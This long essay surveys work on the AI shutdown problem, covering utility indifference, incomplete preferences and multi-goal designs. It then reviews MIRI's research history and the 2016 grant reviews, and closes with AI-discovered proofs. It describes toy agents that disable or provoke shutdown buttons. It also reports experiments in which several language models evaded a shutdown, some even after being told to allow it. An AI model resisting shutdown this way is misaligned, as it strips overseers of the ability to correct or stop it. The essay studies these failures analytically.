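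Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to a small model. An agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written one utility function for the agent's ordinary task, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent has five properties:

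1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary task.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to resist shutdown. They reject the idea of punishing the agent for tampering with the button, because it would still gain by staying on and so would look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

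Combining the two utility functions directly doesn't work well either. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and the shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. If shutting down were worth 20 instead, the agent would gain by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making shutdown worth exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the task is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve much more, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

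### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that the agent should keep the two values equal by itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility U depends on the task function U_N, the shutdown function U_S and a correction term f:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

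Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E(U_N | no press, *a*) is the value it expects from the task if it takes that action and nobody presses the button. If the task is worth 10 and shutdown 4, the correction is 6, so after a press the agent gets 4 + 6 = 10, the same as if nobody had pressed.

The first property holds because, after a press, the correction is constant and the agent can only do well by shutting down. The fifth holds in a sense, since the agent works on its task exactly as if it were sure that nobody would press the button. It also won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely.

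The fourth property fails. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machinery stop after a press would reduce the task's value from 10 to 9.9. If the agent includes this feature, shutdown is worth 4 and the correction is 5.9, so the agent gets 9.9 with or without a press. If it omits the feature, a press would leave the machinery running, which the shutdown function might score at −100. But the correction would rise to 110, so the agent would get 10 either way. It therefore omits the feature. A harsher score for leaving the machinery running wouldn't help, because the correction would rise to offset it.

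The second and third properties hold only in part. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could also build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed.

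Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as building an agent that wants to keep its shutdown switch working but doesn't mind whether anyone uses it. The formula makes the agent indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, but also to whether pressing it has any effect. Soares and colleagues suspected that this was hard to fix because the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict. An agent devoted entirely to its task would put no effort into maintaining its shutdown system, while one that protected the system above all else might do little except check it repeatedly. The list doesn't specify how much effort the agent should put into protecting the system.

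### Later versions of indifference

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) offered a construction with proofs and a simulator. In its example, an agent runs a factory that makes ten cars in each time step, and it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public plans to press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2, which would cut earnings from 20 a step to 10. The agent can give up one car in a step to lobby to delay the press. Without a correction, it did so at every level of influence above zero that Holtman tried.

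Holtman's correction adds a one-time amount to the agent's utility when the button is pressed. This amount equals the utility the agent would have gained from then on without the press, minus what it can gain under the new rules. With this correction, the agent made petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric ones and never lobbied.

The payment also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example, because it depends on the actual state of the world at the time of the press and so would be zero after tails. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this kind of reasoning, about what would have happened without the press, might solve the problem.

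Holtman's agent also has a reason to preserve its shutdown rules. Roughly, the compensating term in its utility function subtracts the utility that an obedient successor would get after the press. If the agent lets its rules become corrupted, its successor gets less than the amount subtracted, and the agent counts the difference as a loss. Holtman claims that his agents have all five properties and a sixth that he added in a large class of universes.

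The class excludes what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring, and no design could be corrigible. In another, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete its correction term, and six cars are enough. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the agent's reward function, which raised the number of cars needed to 5,006, since each car is worth 2. But a large penalty can lead the agent to spend heavily on protection against meteorites. It also lets anyone extort a couple of cars by threatening to alter the reward function.

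A more important condition is that tampering with the button must involve some loss for the agent. In Holtman's simulations, a simple version of the agent would disable the button if doing so raised production by 1 per cent in a single step. Holtman thinks engineers can usually make the loss from tampering large enough. Even so, this agent behaves much like the one that wouldn't give up 0.1 to keep its machinery under control.

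*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) covers any change of goal, including shutdown. The construction first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put resources into preventing them. It then gives the agent a new reward for each action, equal to the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward.

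Suppose walking straight to a target while refusing updates is worth 10, a detour to disable the update signal is worth 9, and walking straight there while accepting updates is worth 6. With a bonus of 0.1, the new rewards for the direct route are 10 if the agent refuses updates and 10.1 if it accepts them. The detour gets at most 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts updates.

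Hudson claims to meet the first three properties and the fifth, and gives an extension for the fourth. However, the agent must predict well what would happen if it refused, and tampering with the update channel must again lower its reward at least slightly. In the basic version, an agent that gives up 0.1 of reward to repair the channel gets nothing in return.

### Incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses decision theory to prove three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues do. Under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second theorem shows why an agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among lives of the same length, prefers those with more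 facts. If short and long lives can each contain 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs.

The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent is indifferent between discovering 6 facts today and 4 tomorrow, and discovering 6 today and then shutting down. If it is at all patient, it might prefer 5 facts today and 6 tomorrow to 6 today and 4 tomorrow. It would then also prefer 5 today and 6 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. It might likewise prefer 6 today and 4 tomorrow to 7 today and 2 tomorrow, in which case it would give up a fact today to cause shutdown. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to avoid or cause shutdown, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

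Thornley uses the theorems to look for an assumption that a useful agent could do without. He chooses completeness, which requires that whenever an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one creates a preference. People often violate it. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in teaching and one in music, and still have none after a small rise in teachers' pay. The agent he proposes has preferences between lives of the same length but never between lives of different lengths.

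For example, suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 1 paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a later one with 3. If it resists, the chances are reversed, but the effort leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case. An ordinary agent expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. The new agent compares the options separately for early and later shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the early case and 3 instead of 2 in the later one, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is the wrong one.

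The drawback is that the agent can be reckless. Suppose it can either earn $1 for its owner by honest work, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another $100. It steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early, even though the expected total is about $3 instead of $100. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft.

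Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, regards such losses as a large sacrifice for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this type to collect coins, and the agents learned to choose at random between short and long games. Thorstad points out that they would still choose at random if the long game offered far more coins. Hudson adds that these agents can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The fourth property isn't guaranteed either. It relies on agents that want helpers making exact copies of themselves, which is expected because copies with different preferences would be harder to produce.

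### Several goals or one

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the five desiderata and claims the first complete formal solution. The agent has five separate utilities. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a failure of deference.

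Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can have all five properties in every environment where the agent can rewire its own reward to a permanently high value. This doesn't refute Holtman, whose agent judges the future by its current reward function and so gains nothing from rewiring it.

Nayebi's agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. It therefore waits for permission before every action, which makes the problem much easier. The fourth property holds because, by Nayebi's definition, any successor the agent creates inherits the same five utilities. The work on tiling, by contrast, is meant to explain why an agent would choose to build such a successor.

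The theorem for more than one round also has a severe restriction. Let γ be the value the agent puts on a reward one step away, as a fraction of the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with γ. That quantity is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the smallest margin is less than that weight, so the theorem can apply only if γ is below one ninth. An agent that impatient can hardly plan at all, so the conflict between patience and safety that Thornley found appears here too.

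Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, deliberately give up the third property. Their AI's goal is to be shut down, so if it escapes human control, it should switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, for instance by threatening them. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is not so serious.

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would do useful work because the people in charge asked for it, and would try above all to help them find and correct its flaws. Harms hoped that the separate desiderata would follow from this one aim, and that it would remove the conflict between maintaining the button and pursuing a separate task. This is the closest anyone has come to looking for a criterion first. But Harms called his formal version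 "faux" corrigibility, and it isn't a construction that meets the 2015 list.

### Is corrigibility unnatural?

Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, wrote in 2022 that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which chooses actions for their results. An agent that pursues a result also has reason to stay in operation long enough to achieve it, so any exception for the shutdown button conflicts with the rest of its reasoning. People who share his view doubt that we can avoid the problem by building agents that reason differently, because they expect that solving problems beyond human ability requires searching for actions that lead to a desired result.

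Holtman thinks the difficulty is exaggerated. He has pointed out in online discussions that the 2015 paper proves only that one approach fails, and that MIRI has not proved corrigibility impossible. In his opinion, people retelling the result turned a failed attempt into a myth that the problem is extremely hard. He now traces the failure to a technical mistake. Soares and colleagues calculated what the agent should expect after learning that nobody pressed the button, when they should have calculated what would have happened if nobody had pressed it. He also felt that people had ignored his solution, and in one discussion counted two people who had read the paper. One reader replied that solving the toy version would be a big deal, but that most of the difficulty lies in getting a training process to produce the intended agent.

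Holtman is right that nobody has proved corrigibility impossible, and his correction deals with the coin example. But his simulations and Hudson's formula show that an indifferent agent has little reason to maintain its button. This problem remains from the original paper, although it may be a weakness of indifference and not of goal-directed agents in general. Yudkowsky and Holtman may also disagree less than they appear to. In one of Holtman's later designs, the agent judges its actions by their consequences in an imagined world where the button doesn't work. Holtman has said he might accept Yudkowsky's statement, depending on the definitions.

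Others doubt that a list of properties is the right place to start. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still counts how to design an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It also describes an alternative from Paul Christiano, in which training that rewards deference would make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state the agent tends to return to. On this view, a designer need not get every property exactly right at the start. Even Soares and colleagues would have preferred an agent that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but they did not know how to formalise this.

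Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request suggests that something is wrong. This is a fair criticism of using the theorems to predict disaster. However, Soares and colleagues had already considered a case where a request wouldn't help, because the agent misinterprets what people want. If programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and it starts drugging people, it will gladly learn from the programmers which drugs work best, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it.

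### What a complete construction would settle

A construction with all five properties, and no special conditions on how much the agent loses by tampering, would prove that the desiderata are consistent. It would also show how much of its task an agent has to give up to keep its button working, which we can't work out from the list alone. It would weaken the claim that corrigibility is unnatural, though perhaps not by much if the construction were contrived.

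A construction that met every property on the list wouldn't show that the list is the right one. Holtman later described an agent that provably satisfies every desideratum he considered but is still less corrigible than people would want. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have proposed further requirements, such as keeping people well enough informed to know when to press the button and making sure that shutting down does no harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can have the properties that corrigibility requires in a single round and still do more harm than good on average. The construction would also assume a definition of shutting down. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, it is unclear whether shutting down means stopping the cranes at once, making the site safe first or taking everything down.

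The construction also wouldn't explain how to train such an agent. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling the models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Clearer instructions don't make a toy agent with a fixed utility function more obedient, so even a complete construction might be of little use for understanding systems like these.

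This case is therefore incomplete. Holtman and Nayebi each claim to have met the whole list, but Holtman's agent depends on tampering having a downside for it, and Nayebi's must ask permission at every step and can hardly look ahead.

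## Whether the known successes are a fair sample

Most constructions that lead nowhere are forgotten. Corrigibility is an exception. It is still unsolved, but it is well known because people who build AI want a solution. Historians write about Weierstrass's function because it proved to be typical of continuous functions, and about the hollow cube because topologists later explained it. A function from the 1870s that broke some expectation and then had no further use would now be unread in an old journal. Few people would have heard of forcing or Scott's model of the lambda calculus if they had not led to theories.

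Histories that leave out most failures can make odd constructions seem far more successful than they are. Suppose mathematicians make 100 odd constructions and 10 lead to a theory. If histories describe 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the other 90, a reader will find 8 successes in 10 cases, when the true rate is 1 in 10. Reading more histories won't help if they all leave out the same failures.

Hindsight adds to the bias, because once a theory exists, people look for its precursors and may credit a construction that merely resembles it. Nautilus, for example, presented Einstein as confronting Weierstrass's monster.

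### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. One could take every construction that MIRI's researchers posted in 2015, for example, and follow each for the same number of years. The length of the follow-up would affect the results. Domain theory developed soon after Scott's construction, but 59 years passed between Weierstrass's lecture and the proof that most continuous functions resemble his, so a ten-year study would have counted his function as a failure.

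Someone would also have to decide what counts as one construction. Eisenstat's untrollable prior shares most of its steps with Demski's prior of 2012, so it could count as a new construction or as a later use of Demski's. Ideally the judges wouldn't know whose work they were assessing, but that is hard to arrange because most people qualified to judge the work are also its authors.

The number of successes should also be judged against the effort spent. Garrabrant estimated in 2021 that MIRI had averaged about four publicly active researchers in agent foundations over the previous decade, or roughly 40 researcher-years. A couple of good theories from that much work would be a much higher success rate than the same number from thousands of researchers over the same period.

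Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show that constructions help unless it were compared with the success rate of other approaches to similar problems. If one construction in ten led to a theory but one in five attempts to write down axioms did, researchers should spend more time on axioms. Such a comparison might be unfair to constructions, though, because people tend to resort to them when confused and so may use them more often on the hardest problems.

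Nobody seems to have made a count of this kind.

### Theories that began elsewhere

Some theories in or near agent foundations did not begin with an odd construction. The oldest is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, which came out of their work on games. Players often do best by choosing at random, so game theory needs to average payoffs, and the payoffs must therefore be numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get these numbers from choices between gambles, at a time when many economists thought that preferences only rank outcomes. For example, if the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, a holiday has a utility of 0.7 for someone who is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

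Their axioms guarantee that these numbers predict all the person's other choices. Morgenstern later recalled that von Neumann asked in astonishment whether nobody had seen this before. Daniel Bernoulli had come close in 1738, when he proposed that people maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This explained why nobody would pay a fortune to play a certain game with infinite expected winnings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew of this earlier construction, but they reached the axioms because they needed numerical payoffs.

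Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a theory of time and causation. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds with several ways of sorting them into classes, called factors, such that choosing one class from each factor picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest collection of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

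Suppose two bits, X and Y, are both 0 with probability 1 per cent and both 1 with probability 9 per cent. X is 1 and Y is 0 with probability 81 per cent, and X is 0 and Y is 1 with probability 9 per cent. The bits are correlated, and the usual methods of causal inference can't determine which influences which. But X is independent of whether the bits differ, because X is 1 with probability 90 per cent, the bits differ with probability 90 per cent, and both are true with probability 81 per cent. X and whether the bits differ are therefore natural choices for the factors. Y depends on both factors and X on only one, so X comes first.

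Garrabrant says he wanted to rescue the idea of time from the loops that arise in decision theory, such as when an agent's choice depends on someone's earlier prediction of that choice. He started from a puzzle and looked for the right definitions.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It deals with an agent too small to include the true state of the world among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent. If going without an umbrella is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, the worst-case expected payoff is 4. If taking an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, the agent takes one. When the agent learns something, it also keeps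 track of what it would have received had it learned something else, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

This theory started from the limitation of Bayesian reasoning and an existing literature on imprecise probabilities. But Kosoy had first studied such incomplete hypotheses in 2017 by generalising logical induction, so a construction did contribute to the theory indirectly.

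John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents, whose main theorems appear in a 2025 paper, concerns when two minds will share a concept. A latent is a hidden quantity that explains why observations go together, such as the bias of a coin. If you toss the coin 2,000 times, the first thousand tosses carry no information about the second thousand once you know the bias, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias accurately. A latent with both properties is natural. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents make the same predictions and one has a natural latent, then any latent the other uses to account for the same correlations determines the natural one, at least approximately. Wentworth began with a hypothesis about the world, that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. One of his examples was a gas, whose distant effects depend on a few summary quantities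 such as temperature.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a similar aim but starts from data compression. An ordinary compressed file is short, but you may have to unpack all of it to answer a single question. Condensation divides the information into pieces and labels each with the variables it concerns. In a record of the weather in London and Paris, whatever the two cities have in common would go into a shared piece, and the rest into a separate piece for each city. A good scheme limits how much you have to read for every possible question. Eisenstat shows that schemes that do this well enough must divide the information in roughly the same way, so different reasoners should end up with similar concepts.

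These theories show that a principled theory doesn't have to start from a construction, but not that starting without one is better. We know about them because they made progress, and failed attempts at axioms are as easy to forget as failed constructions. Of these theories, only von Neumann and Morgenstern's has been used for decades.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 several experts judged MIRI's constructions for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was considering a grant to MIRI. They did so soon after publication, when few people could know what would come of the constructions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) describes twelve reviewers, four of them the funder's own technical advisers and eight of them outside specialists. The specialists assessed novelty, difficulty and quality, while the advisers concentrated on whether the work would make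 AI safer. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains nine of the reviews.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote the paper that did best. They implemented parametric polymorphism, which lets each generation of agents use the same formal system, in a proof-checking program called HOL. The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried it on a real self-updating program. One adviser found the work about as promising as other safety research. The other found it the most impressive of MIRI's papers but less promising than typical safety research, because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and only occasionally by proof.

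The reviewers liked the paper on inductive coherence less. One of the specialists saw no reason why its conditions were the right ones, and questioned, for instance, why anyone should care about a series of sentences each of which implies the next. The algorithm was also extremely slow, and a user who stopped it early would not know how far its probabilities were from their final values. The other specialist wanted an example where it gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't. The adviser saw no deep insight that would carry over to other problems, and thought that a system that misses some pattern could still be safe if it was appropriately uncertain.

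A third paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, deals with forecasts whose results arrive after longer and longer delays. Suppose questions come in ever larger batches, a single coin toss decides every answer in a batch, and the answers arrive only when the batch is over. The right forecast is always 50 per cent. But after a batch of heads, someone who always predicts heads has the best record, and a learner who follows the best record will confidently predict heads throughout the next batch. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this mistake, provided one of the forecasters it consults already makes the best possible predictions. One specialist found gaps in the proof, and Taylor posted clarifications. Another specialist thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and did not expect them to lead to significant future work.

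Logical induction appeared a few months later. Soares agreed that neither the paper on coherence nor the one on delays was compelling by itself. He said they were valuable because attempts to combine them led to logical induction. If he is right, anyone who judged the papers separately would have missed their value.

This case is awkward for the reviewers, but it is a weaker test than it seems because Soares already knew about the logical induction criterion when he defended the two papers. Both appeared in April 2016, two months after Garrabrant had found the criterion. The reviewers' practical objections also remain reasonable, because they apply to logical induction too.

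Soares wrote down his expectations before the reviews arrived. For the paper on coherence, he gave a 60 per cent chance of a lukewarm verdict from an outside reviewer, and 20 per cent each for a good and a bad one. For the paper on delays, he gave only an 8 per cent chance of a good verdict. So the cool reception didn't surprise him. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

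Yudkowsky gave a different reason not to judge this research by its difficulty. He expected techniques that work in practice to have simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. He thought a complicated result usually meant that MIRI was still confused. Eisenstat's small change to Demski's prior gives this view some support. But plenty of simple ideas are useless, so simplicity alone isn't evidence of success.

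### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a critique of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought a mature version would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if there were little other research on the problem, and about a 10 per cent chance given the other research he expected.

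His main argument was that he couldn't find a case where a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious places to look. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but this is a much weaker influence. He also thought training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising, partly because such systems needn't imitate human judgement perfectly to avoid disaster.

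Dewey also argued that the work had won few strong advocates among AI researchers, even among those who took the risks seriously. He saw a weakness in this argument. He believed that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication. He didn't apply that explanation to agent design because he had no comparable endorsements from experts, and because AI researchers had shown interest in other MIRI topics such as corrigibility.

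Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also argued that a small early choice can do lasting damage, as when the designers of the C programming language decided in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

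The example of C supports the case for thinking carefully at the start, but Shannon, Turing and Bayes are the people we remember after forgetting everyone else. Dewey's argument is stronger because he asked about axiomatic descriptions of AI in general, though he named only two. Even so, he wanted the research to continue at about its existing size. He thought a 10 per cent chance of its being very useful made it worth funding, especially as few others would pay for it.

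### Three periods at MIRI

In 2021 Garrabrant divided MIRI's research, which critics and defenders often treat as one long attempt, into three eras named after leading researchers: an Eliezer era from 2001 to 2013, a Benya (Fallenstein) era from 2014 to 2016, and a Scott (Garrabrant himself) era from 2017. Almost all the people changed from one era to the next, but Garrabrant thinks they were all studying agency in general, and that they kept returning to it because it is a natural subject, not because they copied one another. He says researchers in the Benya era used agents that search for proofs because they could prove things about them, not because they expected real AI to work that way.

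He wrote his part of *Embedded Agency* by asking what would make someone care about the constructions of the middle period. This is direct testimony that the constructions helped produce a clearer account of the problem, though it contains no new criterion.

Wentworth disagreed about MIRI's aim. He thought that for most of its history it had worked on particular puzzles, such as tiling and the grain of truth, from which someone might later develop a general theory. He therefore didn't take its slow progress as strong evidence that a general theory is hard to find. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth should count each year of MIRI's work as at least half a year of work on exactly his problem. Counted at half, a decade of work by four people would come to only about 20 person-years.

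Comparing the methods is also hard because different people used them in different periods. FairBot, reflective oracles, parametric polymorphism and logical induction date from before 2017, while finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and condensation came later. If the later theories turn out better, this may be because the people developing them could learn from the earlier work.

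### Mathematics, science or neither

In 2025 and 2026 there was a dispute about how to tell whether a theory of agents is right. Altair places the field between mathematics and science. Unlike a mathematician, who can study any axioms, he wants theorems about real agents. He thinks people have already observed enough agents and need to understand what they have seen, rather than gather observations to decide between theories as a scientist would. He wants to follow the example of the theory of computation, which people largely worked out before they had computers.

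One reader objected that stories of this kind are a biased sample, because people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat theory, since every attempt to make many other intuitive ideas precise has failed. Another reader replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed discoveries that began with pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Galileo's on relative motion. The first reader answered that experiments later corrected or confirmed such theories. This seems right, but both readers were arguing from famous cases, so it doesn't settle how often each approach succeeds.

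Altair used Turing as an example, describing him as someone with considerable experience of computers who was trying to build better ones. Readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that his work on machines came later, and Altair thanked them. The corrected history fits his general point about experiments, but not his picture of a theorist who sets out to solve a practical problem.

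Another objection was that agent foundations resembles string theory, whose critics complain that it makes no testable predictions. Altair said that he does want testable predictions about present and near-future systems, but that after more than three years he had no theory to test yet. Another participant had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, at continuing sequences produced by random programs, the task for which Solomonoff designed his ideal predictor. He reported that they do. He acknowledged that the connection is loose, but it is the sort of evidence that Dewey had failed to find.

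In 2026 a newcomer to the field compared some of its writing with that of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who used algebraic symbols to make speculation look rigorous. Someone else in the discussion asked why researchers with theories about all possible agents weren't applying them to language models, for instance by looking inside one for natural latents. Defenders answered that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that such a system might invent different kinds of AI. That is a reason not to rely on experiments alone, but they still seem worth running, because a theorem about all agents should also hold for the ones we have.

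### Constructions made by machines

AI systems can now produce existence proofs. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

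For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even ignoring the extra overhead. The algorithm is therefore much like a toy existence proof. It is important because of the theory around it. Computer scientists had shown that many problems were at least as hard as 3SUM by converting 3SUM into them. The same conversions turn a fast method for any of those problems into a fast method for 3SUM.

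In this case the second problem was to calculate selected entries in the product of large matrices (tables of numbers). Earlier methods either calculated every entry or calculated each selected entry separately. Claude took a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and left out the operations that affect only unwanted entries. Existing conversions then gave faster algorithms for finding shortest routes through a network, comparing tree-shaped data and several other tasks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams conclude that the conversions were valuable whether or not the problems were hard.

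Agent foundations has few conversions of this kind. A machine that found an agent with all five corrigibility properties would not also solve tiling or logical uncertainty. A bare existence proof is therefore worth much less in agent foundations than in a field that has already worked out how its problems are related.

The two authors also had a lot left to do. According to Vassilevska Williams, Claude reinvented results it could have cited, and its proof relied on random choices and was one only an expert could read. She and Alman removed the randomness, simplified the algebra and extended the method to questions that arrive one at a time.

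She also found that people had nearly reached the result. She had suggested the same approach to her students in 2019, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, tried it on several algebraic identities without success. His notes lay untouched from March 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave the notes and Coppersmith's paper to two publicly available Claude models and asked them to refute a related set of conjectures. Each did so in under half an hour and, after another request, found the kind of algorithm needed for 3SUM. Without the notes, each model failed to refute the conjectures in all three attempts. She ran the successful version only once per model, so the experiment is small. Still, an approach that had seemed unproductive was close to a major result. A construction in agent foundations may likewise seem isolated because the few people who tried it stopped too soon.

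There can also be a proof before anyone understands it. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes another standard assumption. The 3-SAT problem is to choose "true" or "false" for n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Computer scientists had assumed that the worst-case time grows exponentially with n, but the new algorithm is faster. A research version of Claude discovered it, and there is a formal proof in Lean. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

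A proof like this would show that a list of desiderata is consistent. It would help less with the next step, finding the criterion behind the construction, unless someone also studied why the construction works. The machine might do that too. A commenter working with Claude found that alternatives to FairBot have the same basic properties.

Choosing which properties a construction should have is a separate problem. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion from March 2026, one participant said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was good at simple tests but had "mediocre taste" and was otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". That was seven months before the proofs about 3SUM and 3-SAT, so it is poor evidence of what AI can do now. But a proof checker can confirm only that a construction has the listed properties. Someone still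 has to judge whether those properties are worth having, and that judgement matters more as constructions become easier to produce.

Machines could also supply the missing count of how often a construction leads to anything. A system could search for constructions to fit a thousand different lists and record every failure as well as every success, though its owners would have to publish the whole record.
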